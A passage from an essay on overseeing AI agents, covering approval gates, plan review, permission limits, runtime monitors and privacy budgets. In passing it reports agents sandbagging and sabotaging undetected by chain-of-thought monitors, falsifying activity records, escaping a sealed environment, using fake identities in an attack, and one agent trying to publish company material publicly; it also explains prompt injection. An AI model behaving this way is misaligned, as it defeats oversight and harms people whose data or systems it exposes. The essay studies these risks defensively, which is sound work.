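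These people ran divisions and hospitals, yet at each level of government they thought others made the real decisions. Weiss concluded that many policies form by accretion. Someone writes a memo, someone else edits a draft regulation, and each small step rules out a few alternatives until only one course remains. She contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy and his advisers met to work out a response.

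Policy can form through improvisation. A local program phones a federal agency to ask what to do when it has more applicants than places, and a staff member makes up an answer. Three more cities call with similar questions and get the same advice, which becomes policy. A decision can also be a side effect of another one. If an agency short of office space moves to a suburb with poor public transport, it has in effect decided to employ fewer people from the inner city, even if another of its offices is trying to recruit them.

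An agent's early workaround can become a precedent in much the same way. Suppose the first customer with a late parcel is furious, and the agent refunds $45. That refund stays in the record the model uses to generate its next response. By the twentieth parcel, $45 has become the usual amount, though neither the agent nor anyone else has compared it with a smaller refund, such as $10.

Weiss's evidence is mostly about how decisions felt to officials, who had reasons to play down their part. She noticed that they were more aware of other people's power than of their own influence. She also quotes Henry Kissinger, who said that officials first falsified records to hide a single strike on Cambodia in 1969, and then kept doing so "by rote". His account may be true, but it was also convenient for him.

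The agencies she described differed from an AI agent in ways that matter for control. They took small steps across many offices and months, whereas an agent's trajectory lists every tool call in order. Top officials often received a finished proposal that they could not reject without serious political damage. A reviewer who rejects an agent's draft wastes some computing time and may miss a deadline, provided the agent has not yet done anything irreversible.

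Derek Parfit describes a different case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the harmless torturers, in which everyone decides something but no one's decision seems to matter. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a dial a thousand times. The victim cannot feel any single turn, but ends up in severe pain. Then the torturers change the arrangement. Each now presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. In the passage quoted in the New Statesman, the victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

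Parfit thought the torturers were still acting wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong when it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, at least if those involved know that enough others are doing the same. This explains how someone can be to blame for a negligible contribution, but an approval gate that can refuse only one button press would still leave 99.9% of the pain.

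The example of the torturers fits a program that becomes a little less secure with each of hundreds of edits. But most of an agent's edits also do something useful, while a torturer's button has no other use. The torturers also know what they are doing together, and nobody may be tracking the total damage from an agent's edits.

A model selected every tool call, and someone gave it the tools, so it is usually too strong to say that no decision led to the harm. Often, though, no one intended the harm.

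### A decision about the whole course

Alternatively, a decision may exist, but not at any one step. The standard puzzle here is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, from *Morality and Action* (1994). A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can leave the dial alone or receive $10,000 for turning it up by one. He can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighboring settings, but at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to return to 0.

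If "≻" means "he prefers", his preferences are

1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, 3 ≻ 2, …, 1000 ≻ 999, but 0 ≻ 1000.

A reviewer who compared each setting only with the one before would approve all thousand steps. The man would also be right to accept any one offer if it were the only one. The problem is to explain what he does wrong by accepting them all.

The usual answer is that he should choose a stopping point in advance, say 300, and keep to it. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains how a plan could help. People make partial plans, fill in the details later and normally treat the main points as settled, which keeps their choices consistent over time. White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) recounts Bratman's view that it is irrational to drop a plan when you can foresee that you will regret dropping it. Quinn thought a reasonable plan still binds as long as it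 correctly anticipated the facts.

White objects that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the man can clearly go wrong without breaking a plan. Suppose he never makes one. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue, without appealing to a plan, that the man's whole series of choices is irrational even though no single choice in it is. The man wants a reasonably pain-free life, which is a vague goal, and no particular turn of the dial ruins it. White accepts that the series matters but wants something that can guide each choice. He proposes judging the man's choices by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the man adopted one.

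White's answer is the most useful for agents, because people can set a sensible plan for an agent that has none of its own. When an agent does write a plan, that plan is weaker than a plan in Bratman's sense. It is text in the record, and although the model processes the record again before each step, it may not follow the plan. If the program replaces that part of the record with a summary, the plan may disappear.

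Some agents behave as though they have settled something. Claude Mythos 5, for example, never reconsidered its conclusion that Anthropic's test environment was fake. That resembles the stability Bratman describes, although the model had settled on a belief rather than an intention. The steps that AISI's agent took against the open-source project make sense together as the pursuit of one aim, so it is reasonable to say that a decision lay behind them, even though no single step contained it. No comparable decision lay behind the feedback leak.

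The self-torturer also has advantages that someone overseeing an agent may lack. He knows from the start what the higher settings will do to him, he can read the current setting, and he receives both the money and the pain. A company whose program is slowly becoming less secure has no dial showing how far the decline has gone, and its customers may suffer most of the damage.

### A decision that people cannot read

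A third possibility is that the agent does decide to cause harm, but the people overseeing it cannot tell. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers use other models to monitor it. This can work well. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that they were exceeding their authorization. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper in which several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

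OpenAI tests its models for "monitorability", which it defines, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, by how much incriminating information about a model's misbehavior appears in its chain of thought. Astra's full safety document reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

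The OpenAI overview adds that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. It could also sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It therefore thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model can do those without writing much down. It also stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The results therefore show that a model like Astra can conceal a harmful decision, but not that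 it does so in ordinary work. OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

This text may become even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "looped" models, which pass information through the same internal layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without writing it out. The experts it quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque.

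An agent's actions reveal much of its intention. Anscombe remarked that mentioning what a man is doing is a good way to say something true about his intentions. People did not need to read the private reasoning of AISI's agent to see what its fake identities were for. Hidden reasoning matters more when the actions could have an innocent explanation, as when a poor test result could be either sabotage or a genuine failure.

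A fully readable chain of thought would also have been little help with the feedback leak, because it might have contained only "The file is ready, so I'll send it to the agency."

### Responsibility and control

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organization. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

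*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) argues that responsible people are easier to find when the outcome is described more narrowly. It may be impossible to find one person who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but easier to find who neglected the usual precautions while drilling the well. The paper also argues that ignorance is a poor excuse when a fault is common enough for any competent official to expect it. By that standard, an administrator who gives an agent access to both customer records and outside email should expect that it might combine them.

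*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that philosophers are too quick to conclude that individuals escape responsibility for what they do together. In other work, Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from "fragmented" responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the feedback leak looks fragmented. The administrator is responsible for the combination of permissions, the user perhaps for a vague request, and the developer for the model's poor judgment about what to attach. Unlike the case of Thompson's officials, this one still leaves a gap in responsibility, because the model made most of the choices and blame or punishment probably means nothing to it.

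Control depends on something else, namely whether a refusal at some point would have worked. To test this, keep everything before that point the same, refuse the action, let the agent continue and see whether the harm still happens. Because agents behave partly at random, the answer is a difference between two probabilities:

control at a point = P(harm if allowed) − P(harm if refused).

Engineers can estimate how much a single decision contributes to a harm by running many copies of an agent from the same saved record in a simulated office, allowing the decision in some runs and refusing it in others. Suppose, with invented figures, that customer records leak in 90 of 100 runs when the agent is allowed to email them to an outside agency. When an approval gate refuses the email, they leak in 30 of 100, because the agent puts the file in a folder that the agency can open. Refusal then lowers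 the risk by 60 percentage points. If the harm is instead a total of at least $10,000 across 400 refunds, refusing only one refund barely changes the risk.

The calculation does not depend on who made a decision, or whether anyone did. The open-source maintainer in AISI's tests had no part in the agent's plan, but their refusal stopped it. A mail server that held back any attachment containing home addresses could have stopped the feedback leak, although nobody had decided to disclose the addresses. The administrator may bear more of the blame than anyone else, but may have been on holiday when the email went out and unable to stop it.

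Responsibility and control are easy to confuse in a nuclear launch because the president both makes the decision and can prevent the launch by refusing. For an agent, designers should look for a step where refusing approval would prevent the harm, ideally one that every route to the harm passes through, even if nobody would otherwise make a decision there.

In later work, Thompson wanted organizations to name particular people in advance to watch for defects in the organization's structure and to answer for failing to correct them. For an office agent, one of those people could be responsible for checking that the mail server really holds the file.

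## Should approval come before the work starts or at the point of no return?

If approval comes before an agent starts, a single refusal rules out every way the task could go wrong, but the approver does not yet know what the agent will do. At the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent or undo the harm, the approver can review the actual email or payment. By then, though, the agent may have several ways to cause the same harm, and requiring approval for one leaves the others open.

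### Routes and gates

Suppose that, in the customer feedback example, the agent could get the home addresses to the design agency in any of three ways:

- read the records → email the file to the agency
- read the records → save the file in a folder the agency can open
- read the records → post the file on the project's website

A gate on email closes only the first route. Gates on email, the folder and the website close all three, and so does a single gate on reading the records. In general, a set of gates can prevent a harm only if every route to the harm crosses at least one of them. A single gate is enough only if it stands at a chokepoint, a step that every route shares.

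Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), worked out the mathematics of this for break-ins to computer networks. An attack graph is a map of what an intruder could do. Each point is a state of the network, each arrow is one step by the intruder, and each path from the start to the goal is a complete break-in. Let R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ be the sets of steps that make up those paths. A set of steps C is "critical" if

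C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i,

which means that C includes at least one step from every path. An intruder who cannot take any of the steps in C cannot reach the goal.

A computer can check whether a proposed set is critical by deleting the set's arrows from the map and looking for any remaining path, which takes time proportional to the size of the map. Finding the smallest critical set is much harder. It is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Jha and colleagues offer a shortcut that repeatedly picks the step involved in the most remaining routes, and they prove a limit on how much larger than necessary the resulting set can be.

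For the feedback leak, the shortcut would pick reading the records, because all three routes begin there. This is a true chokepoint, but a gate there would do almost no good, because the agent has to read the feedback to summarize it and the approver would say yes. The small network that Jha and colleagues use as their example has a similar step. The intruder had four kinds of action available and needed three of them, so blocking any one of those three would have stopped the attack. But one of the three was a remote login of a kind that regular users make every day.

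A gate therefore has to stand where the routes meet, and the approver there has to be able to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The president's launch order meets both conditions, but agents' tasks vary much more. An agent that pays suppliers may have one good place for a gate, if all the money leaves through one bank account. The feedback task needs gates in three places. An agent that answers customers all day may have no practical place for one, since any of its messages could contain a damaging promise.

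### Approving the plan

The earliest point at which to require approval for a particular task is when the agent has made its plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. A lead model writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can accept the plan, edit its steps or ask for a new one, and the agents do not start until the user accepts. Correcting a misunderstanding at this stage is much easier than after hours of work. The user can also fix the plan using knowledge the agent may lack. For example, if the plan is to buy a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft officially sells that charger can change the shop.

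These plans are short, with a median of two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks. For the feedback task, the plan might be "collect and sort the customer feedback" and "share the results with the redesign team." A user could notice that the agent had picked the wrong database or agency, and a careful user might add "leave out names and addresses." But the user could not tell from the plan that the agent would attach the whole working file, because the agent had not yet chosen an attachment.

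A longer plan would give the user more to check, but an agent learns things during the work that change what it should do next. The lead model in Magentic-UI can write a new plan partway through, which the user must also approve, but it does so only when it judges that the old plan no longer works. The feedback agent would have had no reason to ask for a new plan, because emailing the file was a way of sharing the results.

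Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. The participants often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences, and one said planning was their favorite part of the interface from a safety perspective. Another admitted being lenient about plans because they did not yet clearly understand how the system worked. Participants also wanted to keep adjusting the plan during the task, because neither they nor the AI was likely to think of everything beforehand.

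People do seem to read plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. If these users are like the people in the Microsoft study, though, many reject a plan because they want the job done differently, not because they find something dangerous in it.

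### Limiting what an agent can combine

A company can also decide, before there is any task, which permissions an agent may hold at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) considers three properties:

- A: the agent processes input from sources that may be untrustworthy.
- B: the agent can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

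An agent may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them. Without A, the hidden instructions never reach the model. Without B, the agent has access to little worth stealing, and without C, it can't send stolen data out.

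Meta's main example is an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so its designers have to restrict one. They could let it read only messages from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no private data, let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft.

The feedback agent has all three properties as well, but only because customers wrote the feedback and the company cannot vouch for it. If the database instead held staff notes on calls with customers, property A would disappear and the rule would let the agent work alone, even though it could leak the same addresses. Limiting the agent to trusted recipients would not have stopped the leak, since the agency was one, but a person who checked the contents of the draft could have caught it. Meta acknowledges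 that the rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

To prevent accidents as well as attacks, a company could forbid B and C together, wherever the input comes from. The agent could not then leak the records by itself, but it could not send the summary either. The company could solve this by dividing the work into two sessions. The first reads the database and writes a one-page summary, but has no contact with the outside. The second has email but no access to the database, and sends the page. Only the page passes between them, so a person can read everything that might leave the company at the handover. If nobody reads it, some addresses could still leak in the summary.

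This approach becomes difficult when agents have many tools. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools and 1,140 possible groups of three. An administrator might be able to review the pairs, but some harms need three or more tools. Permissions are also imprecise. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which specific actions an agent may take. For example, permission to email the agency covers both the one-page summary and the file of addresses.

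### Asking before an irreversible step

Magentic-UI asks for approval before irreversible actions as well as before the work starts. Its developers label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The program always asks the user before uploading a file, which is labeled always irreversible, and never before scrolling down a page. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model assesses each click and decides whether to ask. Participants in the Microsoft study wanted to be asked about payments, emails and subscriptions, but half of them thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart.

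Irreversible actions are a small part of what agents do. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analyzed 998,481 tool calls that other companies' agents had made using Claude models. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a gate on irreversible actions would require

10,000 actions × 0.008 = 80 approvals.

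At one minute each, 80 approvals would take an hour and twenty minutes. Approving all 10,000 actions would take more than four working weeks.

The real number of approval requests could easily be higher. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where an agent may make hundreds of small edits before it does anything final. An office agent probably sends far more emails than a coding agent. Sorting mistakes would also add requests. If the program labeled 1 percent of the 9,920 reversible actions as irreversible, it would request 99 unnecessary approvals, more than the 80 necessary ones. Anthropic also had Claude judge each call separately, so the 0.8 percent does not include actions that are reversible alone but do lasting damage together.

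In the feedback example, the email to the agency would be one of the 80. The gate would stop it after the file was attached, at the last moment when a refusal could help. To make that refusal likely, the request should show the approver the first few rows of the file as well as its name.

The same gate might not catch the route through the shared folder. Saving a file there is reversible until someone at the agency opens it, so a program could reasonably label it safe. A gate on everything that outsiders can see would cover the email, the folder and the website, but it would require approval more often.

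### How carefully people approve

Approval at the point of no return depends on someone reviewing each request carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. By August 2026, the company reported that its users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

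Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

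The company compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a model checks each tool call and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This is an approval gate with a model as the approver. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

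These results come from a company's article announcing the product it tested. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care with a database they would have to repair themselves. But the commands were obviously dangerous, which should have made them easy to catch. An approver who has to remember what the agent read an hour ago has a harder job. Adding more approvers of the same quality would not help much. If three people each independently missed 86.4 percent of dangerous commands, 64 percent would get past all three.

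It is unclear whether these results apply to someone who has to approve 80 irreversible actions. The testers were catching almost nothing after 50 prompts, but most of the commands they saw were routine, and people may stay more alert if every request matters.

People also turn off approval checks that annoy them. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code's users have at some point turned permission checks off or let the program run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In 2002, Jha and colleagues wrote that administrators often turned off intrusion detection systems that gave too many false alarms.

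In its February study, Anthropic argued against requiring humans to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but its data suggest that step-by-step approval becomes less common as tasks get more complex. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

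### Holding the work as a draft

Staging also reduces the number of approvals. The agent works on a draft that affects nobody, and a person approves the finished draft before it takes effect. Programmers have long worked this way. A developer edits a copy of the program, then opens a "pull request" asking to merge the changes into the main version. An agent can make any number of edits to the copy, and none reaches the live program until someone approves the merge.

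Staging creates a moment much like a nuclear launch. Everyone knows what a release is, the live program hasn't changed yet, and every change must pass through the same point to reach it. This works only if the agent's permissions prevent it from changing the live program any other way.

Staging also gives the reviewer a better comparison, because they can compare the finished draft with the original. Someone who checks edits one at a time compares each version only with the one before, as the self-torturer does with the settings on his dial. Staging works outside programming too. If the agent that refunds customers queues its refunds until evening, the approver sees 400 payments totaling $18,000 before any money leaves.

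Some actions can't be held as drafts until someone approves them. An agent that needs an answer from a supplier, for example, has to send the question now. Drafts also have to be isolated from real systems, since an agent that tests its code against a real mail server may send real emails. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be sealed, before the Hugging Face attack.

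### Can the reviewer judge the whole?

A reviewer who approves one large release instead of 400 small edits has to understand all 400 at once. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied an unnamed medium-sized software company where agents began producing far more code for people to review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labeling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

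| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | Early 2025 level | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of developers reviewing them | Early 2025 level | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Human effort increased even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a reviewer's written comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from about 61 to 245. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a limited capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work did not get it.

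He and colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored work with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, people undo a change only once they notice a problem, so a program that was slowly losing its protections could look fine on both measures. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain. Reviewers who approved without comment may still have read the code carefully. The study therefore shows that review became weaker, but not that anything harmful got through.

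This was a single, unusually enthusiastic company with no limit on developers' spending on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the public AI projects of 224 organizations, found a similar but less uniform pattern. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate fell below 30 percent for contributors labeled "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once.

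Reviewers increasingly rely on AI to understand what they are approving. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. This may well help them, but it puts them in a similar position to a president who hears only the final assessment. If the model's explanation omits a deleted safety check, the reviewer may never learn of it.

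The objection is strongest for large changes to software. Staging works best when the result is much smaller than the work behind it. The feedback task, for example, involves thousands of records but ends in one page and one email, which anyone can read in a minute. For code, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. Reviewers could then focus on changes to payments, passwords and the functions that check users' input. Without staging, they would have just as much code to worry about and less time to look at it before it took effect.

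### Settling the rules in advance

Deciding what people will review is a kind of control, and some writers think it is the most important kind. Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues this about weapons in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. If intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, the next white van that soldiers see may carry explosives or be harmless. Any way of deciding will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes kill innocent people, and reducing one kind of error increases the other.

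Santoro thinks military doctrine, law and political leaders should settle this trade-off beforehand, so that a frightened soldier does not have to settle it again with every van. In his view, control belongs mainly "not at the moment of decision, but at the moment of design." People would still watch the running system for signs that it was going wrong in general, but they would not approve each target.

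Santoro argues that if a situation is too unfamiliar for a system trained on large amounts of data, a tired person with seconds to decide will probably handle it badly too. Santoro is responding to the objection that war is too unpredictable for anyone to set the rules in advance.

Much of this applies to agents. A company deciding whether its agent may email outsiders must weigh the risk of leaks against delays to the work. It should probably make that choice once, carefully, instead of leaving it to whichever employee receives the request. Anthropic's experiment also supports Santoro's argument, since a check engineers designed in advance did far better than people deciding on the spot.

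But his argument concerns an operator who has no time and knows no more than the system does. In office work, an email to a design agency can usually wait an hour, and the employee who approves it may know that the agency has no right to see personal data. A human decision at the last moment is therefore worth more in such cases than in a firefight.

Designers also cannot foresee every sequence of actions. Jha and colleagues' method finds every route in the model of the network, but it misses any route that the model's builders left out. The graphs of these routes also grow quickly. When the researchers expanded their example with two more machines and four more kinds of attack step, among other changes, the graph grew to 5,948 states and 68,364 arrows. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* expresses doubt that this way of building graphs could handle a realistic set of attacks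 on even a modest network. Al Ghazo and Kumar, in *Critical Attacks Set Identification in Attack Graphs for Computer and SCADA/ICS Networks*, later developed an automatic method for networks that include industrial control systems, but the underlying problem is still typically NP-complete.

An agent can also find a route that nobody had considered. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Someone who had approved saving the report to the internal drive would have had no reason to expect this. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

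The late gate worked even though nobody had predicted the failed upload, because it only had to detect an attempt to put company material somewhere public. An agent that chooses among 10 tools at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to examine, but perhaps only three of those tools can send anything out of the company. Designers can put a gate on those three without knowing which steps the agent will take before using them.

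Engineers can also learn from the actions that approval gates block. After the blocked upload, for instance, they could cut off the agent's access to the code-sharing site for any task that doesn't need it, so that nobody has to judge the same request again.

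## Can a rule add up small steps and require approval at a limit?

A shop's agent that can refund up to $50 without asking can give away $18,000 in a day by making 400 refunds of $45. The shop could also require the agent to stop and ask before making a refund that would take the day's total past $5,000. The 112th refund would trigger this rule, and a manager would then review the first 111 together. If the total restarted from zero after each approval, the manager would make three decisions that day, compared with 400 if every refund needed its own approval.

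Applying the rule takes no judgment, because a program records what the agent has done and compares the record with a limit set beforehand. Computer scientists, statisticians and bank regulators have decades of experience with rules like this.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before it breaks one. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances.

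Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties", rules under which some bad thing never happens. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs. Γ is a safety property if every unacceptable run σ has some step i after which it cannot recover:

σ[..i] τ ∉ Γ for every possible continuation τ,

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. Ray's 2026 theorem about gates for agents turns on the same condition. A spending cap meets it, because a run in which the agent has paid out too much has broken the cap whatever happens next.

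One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor is a machine with two states:

| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read (start) | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Block | Allow |

The two states are the yes-or-no entry that lets the machine enforce a rule memoryless checks can't. A machine like this can also express the opposite kind of rule, where an earlier step allows a later one. For example, LEANGUARD has a rule that allows an agent to cancel a flight only after looking up its details.

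In the customer feedback task, Schneider's machine would have stopped the leak, but also the one-page summary. The company wants a more precise rule, that nothing in the email may depend on customers' personal details. Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that rule. Suppose the agent's email proposes a meeting on Thursday. The email reveals a little about a customer if the agent picked the day because of something in that customer's record, but nothing if it would have proposed Thursday anyway. The monitor can't tell which happened, because the email is the same in both cases and the monitor sees only one run.

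A monitor can enforce a cruder rule instead. It could ban emails that contain a home address, but that would let through a reference to "the customer in the lighthouse". Banning all email after reading would block that reference, but it would also block the summary.

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "No customer waits more than an hour for a reply", because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the agent.

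Schneider adds two practical conditions. Designers must identify every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". For the feedback agent, that means the shared folder and the project website as well as email. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's record. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own activity records, and a counter that relied on those records would have given the wrong total.

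### Past access decides future access

Financial firms use the term "Chinese wall" for the barrier between employees who hold the secrets of rival clients. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), turned it into a rule that a computer can apply. They put all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of companies that compete with one another into a "conflict of interest class". An analyst may open a file only if

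- it concerns a company whose files the analyst has already opened, or
- it belongs to a class in which the analyst has opened nothing yet.

Suppose the firm has files on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any of them first. If she opens Oil Company A's files, the computer blocks her from Oil Company B's from then on, but she can still open the bank's. If she starts with Oil Company B's, it blocks her from Oil Company A's instead. To apply the rule, the computer records every access in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. Basin et al. (2012), who refined Schneider's theory, count access rules that depend on history among those he showed to be enforceable.

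Information can leak through a third party even when a rule controls what people read. For example, one analyst might copy something from Oil Company A's files into Bank A's, where a second analyst who works on both Bank A and Oil Company B could read it. Customer feedback could leak in the same way between two agents that shared a folder. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted writing as well. A user may write to one company's files only if the user cannot read any other company's confidential files.

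### When restrictions only grow

*A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy* (Sandhu, 1992) points out that under this rule, a user who has read two companies' files can no longer write anything. A consultant could therefore work normally with one client, but would lose the ability to write once she read a second client's files.

An agent on a long task would soon lose permission to send email. Suppose that at each step it has a 2 percent chance of reading something that bars it from sending email afterwards. The chance that it is still allowed to send email after T steps is 0.98ᵀ, which is 62 percent after 24 steps, 13 percent after 100 and under 2 percent after 200. If the company requires approval instead of blocking the email, a person must approve nearly every email late in a long task, which can lead to approval fatigue.

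Brewer and Nash offered one solution. They set aside a dataset for "sanitized" information, disguised so that nobody could tell which company it came from, and let everyone read it. The one-page summary is the sanitized version of the customer feedback. Brewer and Nash assumed that the disguise would work, but in the feedback task somebody has to check that it does.

Sandhu applied the strict rule to each running program and a looser one to the person using it. John, a consultant, can open one session for the bank and another for the oil company, and each session can read and write only its own client's files. The firm trusts John not to carry secrets between them, since no computer could stop him from sharing them by telephone. The strict rule is meant to contain software that might leak data without his knowledge.

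A company can divide an agent's work into sessions in the same way. In Sandhu's scheme, however, a trusted person connects the sessions, and the untrusted software stays inside them. If an agent saves notes in one session and loads them in the next, the untrusted software connects the sessions.

An approval can also lift a restriction. A manager reads the outgoing page, approves it and resets Schneider's machine to its starting state. This is safe only if the agent also restarts with an empty record. Otherwise the addresses are still in the text that the model uses for its next step, while the monitor's state shows them as never read.

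### Adding up losses of privacy

Unlike Schneider's machine and the Chinese wall, which record whether something has happened, a running total records how much. The best-developed mathematics for running totals comes from differential privacy, a method of answering questions about a database while hiding whether any one person is in it.

The database adds random noise to each answer. A method has a privacy loss of at most ε if including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, an answer reveals almost nothing about one person's record, because the factor is about 1.105 and the answer can be at most about 10.5 percent more likely with the record than without it.

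Repeating the question weakens this protection. Suppose someone asks how many customers on one street returned a product. With a standard kind of noise at ε = 0.1, the answer is typically off by about 14. If they ask 50 times and get fresh noise each time, the average of the answers is typically off by only 2.

The basic composition theorem covers this by plain addition. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states it as a limit: privacy degrades at most linearly with the number of queries. For k queries at ε each,

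ε_total = kε = 50 × 0.1 = 5.

Fifty nearly harmless answers could together identify someone, because some sequence of those answers could be about 148 (e⁵) times as likely with the person's record as without it.

Plain addition assumes the worst, that every answer leans in the same direction. Random noise leans both ways, and much of it cancels out. The advanced composition theorem, as *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) sets it out, uses this to get a lower total in return for a small probability δ, roughly speaking, that the limit fails:

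ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With δ = 0.00001, the 50 queries come to

0.1 × √(2 × 50 × ln 100,000) + 5 × (e^0.1 − 1) ≈ 3.39 + 0.53 = 3.92.

The factor falls from 148 to about 50, but even this overstates the loss. A formula in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) divides the second term by e^ε + 1 and gives a loss of 3.64 for the same queries. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) compared the theorems on other examples and found that the advanced theorem's figure was about 30 to 40 percent above the best possible one.

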